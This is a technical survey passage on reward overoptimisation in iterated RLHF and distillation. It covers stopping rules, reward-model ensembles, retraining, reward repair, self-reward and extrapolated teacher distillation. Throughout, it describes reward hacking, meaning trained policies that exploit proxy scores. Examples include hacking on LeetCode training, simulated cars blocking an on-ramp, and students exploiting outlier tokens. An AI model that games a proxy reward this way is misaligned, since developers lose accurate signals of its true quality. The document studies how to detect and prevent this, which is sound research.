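The simplest such rule is a KL budget, which ends training when the divergence from π_0 reaches a set limit. It assumes that true quality peaks at about the same divergence as in an earlier run where someone measured the peak.

A divergence budget that suits one setup may not suit another. In the three-output example, true reward peaks at 1.18 nats if C starts at one in a thousand and at 2.24 nats if C starts at one in a million. Using the second budget in the first case gives a true reward of 0.36 instead of 0.485. Budgets don't carry over between methods either. The best-of-N experiments of Coste and colleagues ended at 8.4 nats, while some of their PPO runs went past 150, partly because they calculated the divergence differently for the two methods. In the 2026 experiments with reference resets, quality differed greatly even at the same divergence.

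A small enough budget gives a guarantee without assumptions about the reward model. By Pinsker's inequality, a true reward between 0 and 1 can't fall or rise by more than 0.05 within 0.005 nats of π_0.

Disagreement among several reward models is a more direct warning, because at least one of them must be wrong. Coste and colleagues built disagreement into the training objective. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With either method, best-of-N showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples. PPO still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

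This assumes that the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a shared part with variance c² and an individual part with variance u². For J models, the average score has error variance c² + u²/J, while the expected disagreement is u²(J − 1)/J, which doesn't include the shared part. The table shows two ensembles of five.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
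|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first ensemble disagrees a tenth as much as the second, but its average score has five times the error variance. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may well share errors, and shared errors are the ones that keep growing under selection. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that another round is safe.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, detect outliers by fitting a Gaussian to the reward model's internal representations of the starting model's outputs. They flag any later output whose representation has a probability below 1 per cent under that Gaussian. A rising share of flagged outputs is the signal to stop.

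Across four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers. The rule depends on good outputs not being outliers too, but a successful tilt also moves the model toward outputs that used to be rare. In a one-dimensional representation, a shift of two standard deviations would raise the share of outputs flagged as outliers from 1 to 28 per cent, whether or not the shift was an improvement. The method seems best suited to reward models whose exploits look very different from good answers.

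In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. Using it as a signal to stop assumes that exploits are sharp peaks of the proxy reward. The norm also jumps after each reference reset, and iterated distillation resets the reference every round, so a developer would need to compare norms at the same point within each round.

### Stopping with a known error bound

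Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward won't decline if the developer knows how far the proxy can be from it. They measure this distance as the angle between the two reward functions, treated as vectors, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. When a whole reply counts as one action, each vector has one entry per reply, and subtracting the average entry from every entry removes those differences.

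Suppose this angle is at most θ. The rule stops training as soon as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]}{\|\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t\|}<\sin\theta\;\|r-\bar r\|$$

where the norms are ordinary Euclidean lengths and r̄ is the unweighted average reward over replies. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.) The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement. If the movement makes an angle φ with the proxy vector, the condition says that cos φ < sin θ, or φ + θ > 90°. Some true reward within the allowed angle would then fall. If the proxy gain per unit of movement keeps decreasing during training, this stopping point is the best available in the worst case.

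With three replies and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, tilting always moves the policy in a direction within 60° of the proxy. A developer who knew that θ was below 30° could therefore tilt without limit.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on gridworlds and other small simulated tasks. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. If the developer's θ is too small, the rule may give no protection. Estimating θ usually requires labels or expert judgement.

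For language models, the greater problem is that the angle gives every possible reply equal weight. In the three-output example, the correlation between V and r under π_0 is 0.95, but the angle between them is 120°. No movement is guaranteed to be safe at that angle, even though tilting can raise true reward from 0.098 to 0.485. For long texts, replies that the model would never write dominate the angle. Weighting each reply by its current probability fixes this. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation under the current model, so the angle reaches 90° when the covariance is zero.

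### Exploits too rare to see

Even a perfect measurement of the covariance describes only the outputs the model produces now. Suppose the highest-scoring millionth of the starting model's outputs are exploits, and each round of training exactly reproduces best-of-2 sampling.

| Rounds | Share of outputs that are exploits | Chance that 620 outputs include one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 47% |
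| 15 | 3.2% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 65% | almost 100% |

A test during the first several rounds would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, changing V only among the top share δ of scores alters the quality of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the range of V, so a defect there stays hidden until N is around 1/δ. Therefore, no set of labels, however large, can guarantee that quality will keep rising indefinitely.

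A sample with no exploits offers some short-term protection. If 620 outputs contain none, exploits make up less than 0.5 per cent of the model's output, with 95 per cent confidence. An exact round of best-of-2 can at most double any output's probability, so the share stays below 1 per cent after the next round. After seven more rounds, it could be more than 70 per cent. An exponential tilt multiplies probabilities by at most exp(ηR) per round, where R is the range of the reward. This factor is 1.9 for η = 0.63 and rewards between 0 and 1, but it has no limit if the reward has no maximum. This is a good reason to cap the reward or use ranks, and to test every few rounds.

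Real training is less predictable than these formulas suggest. *SimHack* (2026) records 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode programming problems, and finds that when hacking started depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Drawing more samples per prompt made hacking start sooner. A stopping round taken from one run could therefore be too late for another.

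The paper's simulator predicts the distribution of when hacking will begin under a new recipe without running it, and its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of that recipe. Using the simulator to order training prompts and identify risky ones delayed hacking by 96.6 per cent in later runs. The predictions are for detectable hacking, so they may not cover exploits that the detector misses.

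### Curves with several turns

Stopping at the first decline is the best policy only if true quality has a single peak. The earlier counterexample to a general single-peak theorem showed that quality can change direction more than once even for one prompt. Mixing prompts makes this more likely.

Suppose a quarter of prompts are easy, and all their outputs are correct except the top-scoring 10 per cent. On the other prompts, only the top-scoring 1 per cent of outputs are correct. Repeated best-of-2 then gives the following accuracy.

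| Rounds | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 81% | 2% | 22% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 47% | 36% |
| 8 | 0% | 92% | 69% |

A developer who stops at the first decline keeps the original model, which has 23 per cent accuracy. Continuing for eight rounds triples accuracy but ruins performance on the easy prompts. Using the starting model for easy prompts and a heavily selected one for hard prompts would get about 97 per cent right. Gui and colleagues recommend examining prompts individually or in groups when the overall curve changes direction several times. Each group then needs enough labels for its own test.

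HedgeTune has the same weakness. Its residual is zero at every peak and trough, so a root search may return a trough, or a low peak when a higher one lies further on. Gui and colleagues avoid this by computing expected quality across the range of N that the labelled outputs cover.

A developer can save the model after every round, continue a little past an apparent peak and return to the best saved version. This takes extra computation and labels, but it lets the developer undo a mistaken decision to continue. The chosen version's measured quality will probably be too high, because the comparison favours versions whose labelling errors happened to raise their scores. The final estimate should therefore come from outputs that were not used to make the choice.

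## When the reward changes between rounds

A developer who finds that true quality has peaked can replace the reward model instead of stopping. The new scores can come from a reward model retrained on labels for the current outputs, from the model itself, or from a related teacher model. The reward function then changes between rounds, so λ = ηT no longer determines the result by itself.

### How different rewards add up

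Let r_t be the reward that tilts π_t into π_{t+1}. Each exact round multiplies in a factor exp(ηr_t), so after T rounds

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t(y)\Big)$$

The final model is π_0 tilted by λ = ηT times the average reward. We can write each reward as r_t = V + b + e_t, where b is an error that all the reward models share and e_t is an error specific to round t. The shared error adds λb to the exponent, as it would if the reward had stayed the same. The round-specific errors partly cancel if they are independent, as independent distillation errors do.

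The sum also includes the errors of reward models that the developer has discarded. In the three-output example, A is mediocre, B is good and C is bad but overrated (V = 0, 1 and −1). Training on scores of 0, 1 and 2 up to a tilt of 5 lowers the true reward to −0.20. The developer then retrains the reward model and applies another tilt of 5, starting either from the current model or from π_0.

| New scores for A, B, C | True reward, continuing | True reward, restarting from π_0 |
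|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (no repair) | −0.99 | −0.20 |
| 0, 1, 1 (partial repair) | −0.20 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, −1 (full repair) | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With a partial repair, B and C have equal scores, so further tilting keeps C 1.5 times as common as B. Reversing this requires a reward model that scores C below B. After a restart, it's enough that the new reward model doesn't score C above B, because C is still rare.

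The regret bound for changing rewards says more here than it does for a fixed proxy. Let ε_t = r_t − V, and let R be the range of the rewards. Substituting into the bound and dividing by T gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[V]\big)\le\frac{D}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta R^2}{8}+\frac1T\sum_t\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\varepsilon_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\varepsilon_t]\big)$$

The first error term is the reward model's average error on the current model's outputs. If the reward model is frozen, this error tends to grow as the tilt accumulates. A developer can keep it small by labeling outputs of π_t and retraining the reward model on them, since the error is measured on those outputs. The second error term is large if the reward model underrates the comparator's outputs, which is a risk when the training data contain nothing like them.

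The bound is useful only with many small rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, D = 5, and four rounds, its first two terms add up to at least 0.79, so it rules out almost nothing. As before, it applies to the average over rounds, not to the last model.

### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effects of retraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves collecting comparisons, training a reward model on them and optimising a policy against that model. Iterated RLHF repeats all three steps.

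Their policy had 410 million parameters. In each round it generated two replies to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. They then trained a new reward model, starting from the same initial checkpoint each time, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The reward model had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so the tilt must have been limited by the length of training instead. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and tracked scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

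Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. After one round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But some overoptimisation remained in every configuration, and the gains flattened after about three rounds. In all four rounds, the proxy and gold score distributions separated again at high divergence.

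Wolf and colleagues tried training on only the latest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and everything collected so far. Pooling everything gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The pooled set also had four times as many comparisons by the last round, so its size probably explains part of its advantage. The two fixed-size options also clearly beat the first round, which suggests that labels on current outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on the original model's outputs.

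Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using the newest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data by round four.

### What restarting does to the tilt

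Wolf and colleagues also varied where each round's policy starts. Restarting from the initial model was the most robust choice. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. These runs improved steadily, but those that had badly overoptimised did not recover.

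The algebra explains some of this. Suppose each round adds a tilt Λ, and averaging weights amounts to averaging log-probabilities. Restarting resets the tilt to zero, so round four ends at Λ, while continuing ends at 4Λ. The compromise ends at (1 + 3κ)Λ, where κ is the weight on the final model, which gives 2.5Λ for κ = ½. Restarting also removes the influence of old reward models and the fitting errors of earlier rounds.

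Restarting each round also has drawbacks. The model has to relearn whatever it got right in the previous round, and errors specific to the newest reward model no longer average out against older ones. A developer could recover the averaging by restarting and tilting toward the mean of all the reward models. With exact updates, this produces the same family of models as continuing does, but lets the developer choose how strong the tilt is. In the 70-million-parameter runs, that mean did no worse than the newest reward model, so I doubt outdated rewards are the main reason continued training failed. Excess tilt and lost variety seem more likely causes, and Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy.

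A collapsed policy also produces poor training data. Both replies in each comparison came from the latest policy. In the three-output example at a tilt of 9, C makes up 98.8 per cent of the outputs, so only 2.4 per cent of pairs compare C with anything else. The remaining labels don't show whether C is worse than B.

### Why regularised learning can be fast

Theorists study the retraining loop as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks a reply and observes a noisy reward for that reply only. The reward is a label with average V. The learner tries to maximise the true reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_0, and regret is the total shortfall from the best possible value.

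If the learner estimates V with error ε and plays the exact tilt for its estimate, the identity from the first section gives the shortfall as β times a KL divergence. For small errors this is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{2\beta}$$

where π\*_β is the best policy and the variance is taken under it. The loss depends on the square of the error. With t labels the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives log T. Without regularisation, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, and adding up 1/√t gives √T.

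Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a theorem. Their η is 1/β here, and the bound is

$$\text{Regret}=O\Big(\frac{d}{\beta}\,\log(NT)\Big)$$

N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true reward. The eluder dimension d measures how often a learner that has fitted all its past data can still badly mispredict the reward of a new reply. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain replies so that the learner tries them. In a 2024 result that Zhao and colleagues compare with their own, the label count depended on accuracy in a similar way, but the data had to cover the space of replies well. That count also included a fixed term proportional to the square of the coverage constant divided by β². The 2025 theorem does not require good coverage.

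In each round, the algorithm fits its reward estimate to all the data so far and tilts π_0 afresh. Wolf and colleagues got their best results from a similar combination of pooled data and a restart, although they did not add a bonus for uncertainty.

The factor 1/β limits how useful the theorem is in practice. For a problem with K possible replies, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves an upper bound on regret of order (K/β) log²T, up to smaller logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order (K/β) log T. When regularisation is weak, regret is of order √(KT log T), as in an ordinary bandit problem. Ignoring constants, the fast rate applies once β exceeds about √(K log T/T). With 100 replies and 10,000 labels, this threshold is about 0.3. At β = 0.0001, the weight in the experiments above, reaching the fast rate would take more than 200 billion labels if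 rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Regularisation also makes the learner explore. For rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted policy gives each reply at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under π_0. This factor is 37 per cent at β = 1, so a bad reward estimate cannot stop the learner from sampling good replies, but it falls to 0.005 per cent at β = 0.1. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies learners that add no exploration bonus and drops the dependence on the eluder dimension. It assumes that π_0 gives every reply a positive probability.

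All these results assume that labels are right on average. If the labellers share a bias, more rounds make the learner converge faster to the wrong reward. The guarantees also concern the penalised objective, so a β that is too small or too large still tilts the policy by the wrong amount.

### Repairing the reward instead of replacing it

A proxy that is right about most outputs may need only a few corrections. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy r and learn a correction g to add to it. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

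1. Train a policy on the current reward, r + g.
2. Generate behaviour from this policy and from a separate reference policy, and ask which of the two is better.
3. Add the answers to all earlier ones.
4. Refit g.

Comparing against a reference avoids the problem of pairs that contain two copies of the same exploit. The loss for g also favours small, targeted changes. Let 𝒟⁺ be the comparisons that the original proxy ranks correctly and 𝒟⁻ those that it ranks wrongly, and let y be the preferred item in each pair and y′ the other. The loss is

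$$L_{\text{pref}}(r+g)+w_1\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\mathcal D^+}\big[g(y)^2+g(y')^2\big]+w_2\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\mathcal D^-}\big[g(y)^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting preferences. The second discourages g from changing the scores of correctly ranked pairs. For wrongly ranked pairs, the third puts a smaller penalty on lowering the worse item's score than on raising the better one's. This suits proxies that mainly err by overrating exploits. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over time, so g can eventually correct other kinds of error.

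Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a version of PBRR has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the true return is a linear function of known features and preferences follow the standard logistic model. Instead of comparing the current policy with the reference policy, this version sometimes compares two others, chosen for how much the answer would reduce uncertainty. Finding such pairs is intractable in complex tasks, so the version they tested always compares the current policy with the reference, and the regret bound doesn't cover it. A weaker theorem shows that once the tested version's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This theorem requires noiseless preferences of a particular kind, and the simulated labels in the experiments didn't meet this condition.

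The tests used four simulated control tasks with known reward-hacking problems. In one, a proxy for traffic flow rewards average vehicle speed, and self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp. The others involved pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes in a small grid. With the available preference budgets and three random seeds, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. After only two repairs, it was well ahead on three and level with ordinary preference learning on traffic. Replacing its loss with the standard one lowered performance and made it less stable.

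Even with the repaired reward, training for longer eventually made the true result worse in the insulin task, though not in the traffic or pandemic tasks. None of the tasks involved a language model, so it's unclear how well the method works when the outputs are text and the proxy is a neural network.

### When the model scores itself

Human labels are expensive, and language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study training that uses the model's own judgement as the reward, which they call sharpening. Their simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole reply under the starting model, r(y) = log π_0(y). Tilting by it gives

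$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\log\pi_0(y)}=\pi_0(y)^{1+\lambda}$$

Replies that were already likely become more likely. This adds no new information, but it can still help because finding a model's most probable reply is computationally hard, even though scoring a given reply is easy.

Whether sharpening improves quality depends on the covariance between V and log π_0. Huang and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher log-probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at each step). Fine-tuning some of the models on their selected answers preserved much of the benefit. In the three-output example, however, the most common output is the mediocre A, so the covariance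 is negative and sharpening lowers the true reward from the start.

For training on selected samples, they prove that the method works when π_0 gives enough probability to the best replies, and that no method restricted to the same kind of sampling does better in the worst case. Deliberate exploration can reduce this dependence on π_0. The theorems and experiments all cover one round with a fixed π_0 as judge.

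Repeating the procedure with an updated judge is more dangerous than the one-round formula suggests. If each round uses r_t = log π_t, then π_{t+1} is proportional to π_t to the power 1 + η, and after T rounds

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{(1+\eta)^T}$$

With η = 0.5, ten rounds raise π_0 to the power 58, compared with 6 if the judge were frozen at π_0. With a penalty of strength β toward π_0, the exponent follows the same recursion as the equivalent N in mixed best-of-N distillation, so it stays finite only if β exceeds 1. Judges that read a reply and grade it don't follow this formula, but a model that grades its own outputs will probably repeat many of its grading errors from one round to the next, and summing the rewards does not average out these shared errors.

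### A better-informed copy as teacher

Another source of rewards is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* uses this copy as the teacher and aims to train the student toward a reward-tilted version of the teacher's distribution. The reward is never observed, so the method samples one reply from the teacher and one from the student, treats the teacher's as preferred, and trains the student on such pairs with a logistic loss.

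One can work out which reward this implies. For student replies drawn from a fixed policy π_old, the policy that minimises the expected loss is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{teach}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the method's own penalty weight toward the teacher. The implied reward is the log of how much likelier a reply is under the teacher than under the old student. It contains no separate measure of quality, and it vanishes once the student matches the teacher. So the teacher is the natural resting point of training with fresh student samples, even though the target in any single batch lies beyond it. The method had the best average results among comparable ones on mathematics and tool-use benchmarks, with more stable training than earlier self-distillation. The teacher was fixed during that training, so the results do not show what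 happens if the improved student goes on to teach the next one.

### Going beyond a teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and the teacher supplies its own probability for each token. The student then moves toward the teacher's probabilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is the same as maximising the reward log(π_teach/π_ref) with a KL penalty of weight 1 toward any reference model π_ref. Changing the relative weight gives the target

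$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teach}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Their scaling factor λ is the cumulative tilt of the reference toward this implicit reward. At λ = 1 the target is the teacher. When λ is above 1, which they call ExOPD, the target lies past the teacher on the same path.

If reinforcement learning produced the teacher by an exact tilt of π_ref toward some proxy, the log-ratio is that proxy times the teacher's tilt. Setting λ = 1.25 then gives the student 25 per cent more tilt than the teacher without calling the original reward model again. The extra tilt helps if the teacher stopped before its turning point, but does harm if the teacher had already passed it.

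The mathematics teacher in the first experiments was trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where the proxy is close to the true reward. At λ = 1.25 the student beat its teacher by 2.0 points on average, while training the teacher for another 100 steps gained only 0.9. At λ = 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with unusually large log-ratios. They also found that replies kept getting longer as λ rose.

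Later comparisons were less favourable. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on competition mathematics. Benchmarks and training recipes differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Source and student | Before | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |
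| Li and colleagues, R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 78.4 |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* that ExOPD performed worse than its teacher on all four pairs they tried. On the R1-Distill pair, results worsened steadily as λ rose above 1, and by λ = 2 the share of correctly formatted answers had fallen to 64 per cent. They attribute this to sampling noise. The trainer estimates the log-ratio from one sampled token at a time, and extrapolation multiplies part of the estimate's variance by (λ − 1)², a part that does not disappear as the student approaches the teacher. The measured variance was 12.6 times as large at λ = 2 as at λ = 1.

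Noise of this kind does the most harm when the teacher offers little improvement. Reinforcement learning had improved the first study's mathematics teacher by about 31 points, compared with 3 to 16 points for the teachers of Li and colleagues. This difference may explain much of the conflict. Li and colleagues' own method extrapolates the teacher's internal activations, which it computes without sampling. It scored slightly higher than the teacher on all four pairs, but on three the margin was within one standard deviation across training runs.

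*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) instead caps the target's KL divergence from the teacher at each token, usually at 1 nat. If the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of 0.001, the cap keeps the target from giving them more than about 25 per cent. With the Qwen3-4B-Base student, the full method scored 47.2. Removing the cap lowered the score to 43.3, and removing extrapolation altogether lowered it to 34.2. Fang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Because the cap applies to each token separately, it would allow up to 1,000 nats over a 1,000-token reply, so it protects against absurd tokens more than against accumulated drift.

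### Collapse without extrapolation

Distillation can fail badly even when the target is the teacher itself. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. After training, 99.4 per cent of the student's replies hit the 8,192-token limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in 2.1 per cent of its own replies, and none were severely repetitive. The training loss still converged smoothly, and accuracy rose from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent.

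Exactly minimising the KL divergence over whole replies would have made the student match the teacher, which would have avoided this. But the trainer scores each token given the text so far and ignores its effect on later tokens. Once a reply starts to loop, the teacher will probably also predict more repetition, so each repeated token scores well. The update does not penalise the student for having entered the loop. Even before any training, the initial student's replies with the best average scores were disproportionately long and repetitive, and almost none were correct.

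Cui and colleagues tested two remedies that leave the teacher unchanged. The first excluded from the loss any reply that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent. The second fine-tuned the student on good examples beforehand. This avoided the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.4 per cent, though the student was also stronger at the start. Both remedies change which outputs the teacher can reinforce.

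In their successful runs, distillation mostly made correct answers easier to sample. With one teacher, accuracy rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent. But when they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from the initial student and checked solutions by hand, they found no competition problem that only the trained student could solve. We would expect this if distillation reweights outputs the model could already produce.

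### Repeating the extrapolation

All of these teacher-based experiments use a fixed teacher, so they test only one round, however many gradient steps they take. Li and colleagues mention RISE, a method from September 2026 that recursively extrapolates a model along its own training path. The effect of such a loop on the tilt depends on which reference it uses.

Suppose each student becomes the next teacher and the scaling factor is 1.25. If the reference stays at π_0, every round multiplies the total tilt by 1.25, so ten rounds multiply it by 9.3. If the reference is the previous teacher, each round extends only the latest step and adds a quarter as much tilt as the round before. The total levels off at a third more than the first teacher's tilt. With a scaling factor of 2, each step is as large as the last, so the tilt grows without limit even with the moving reference.
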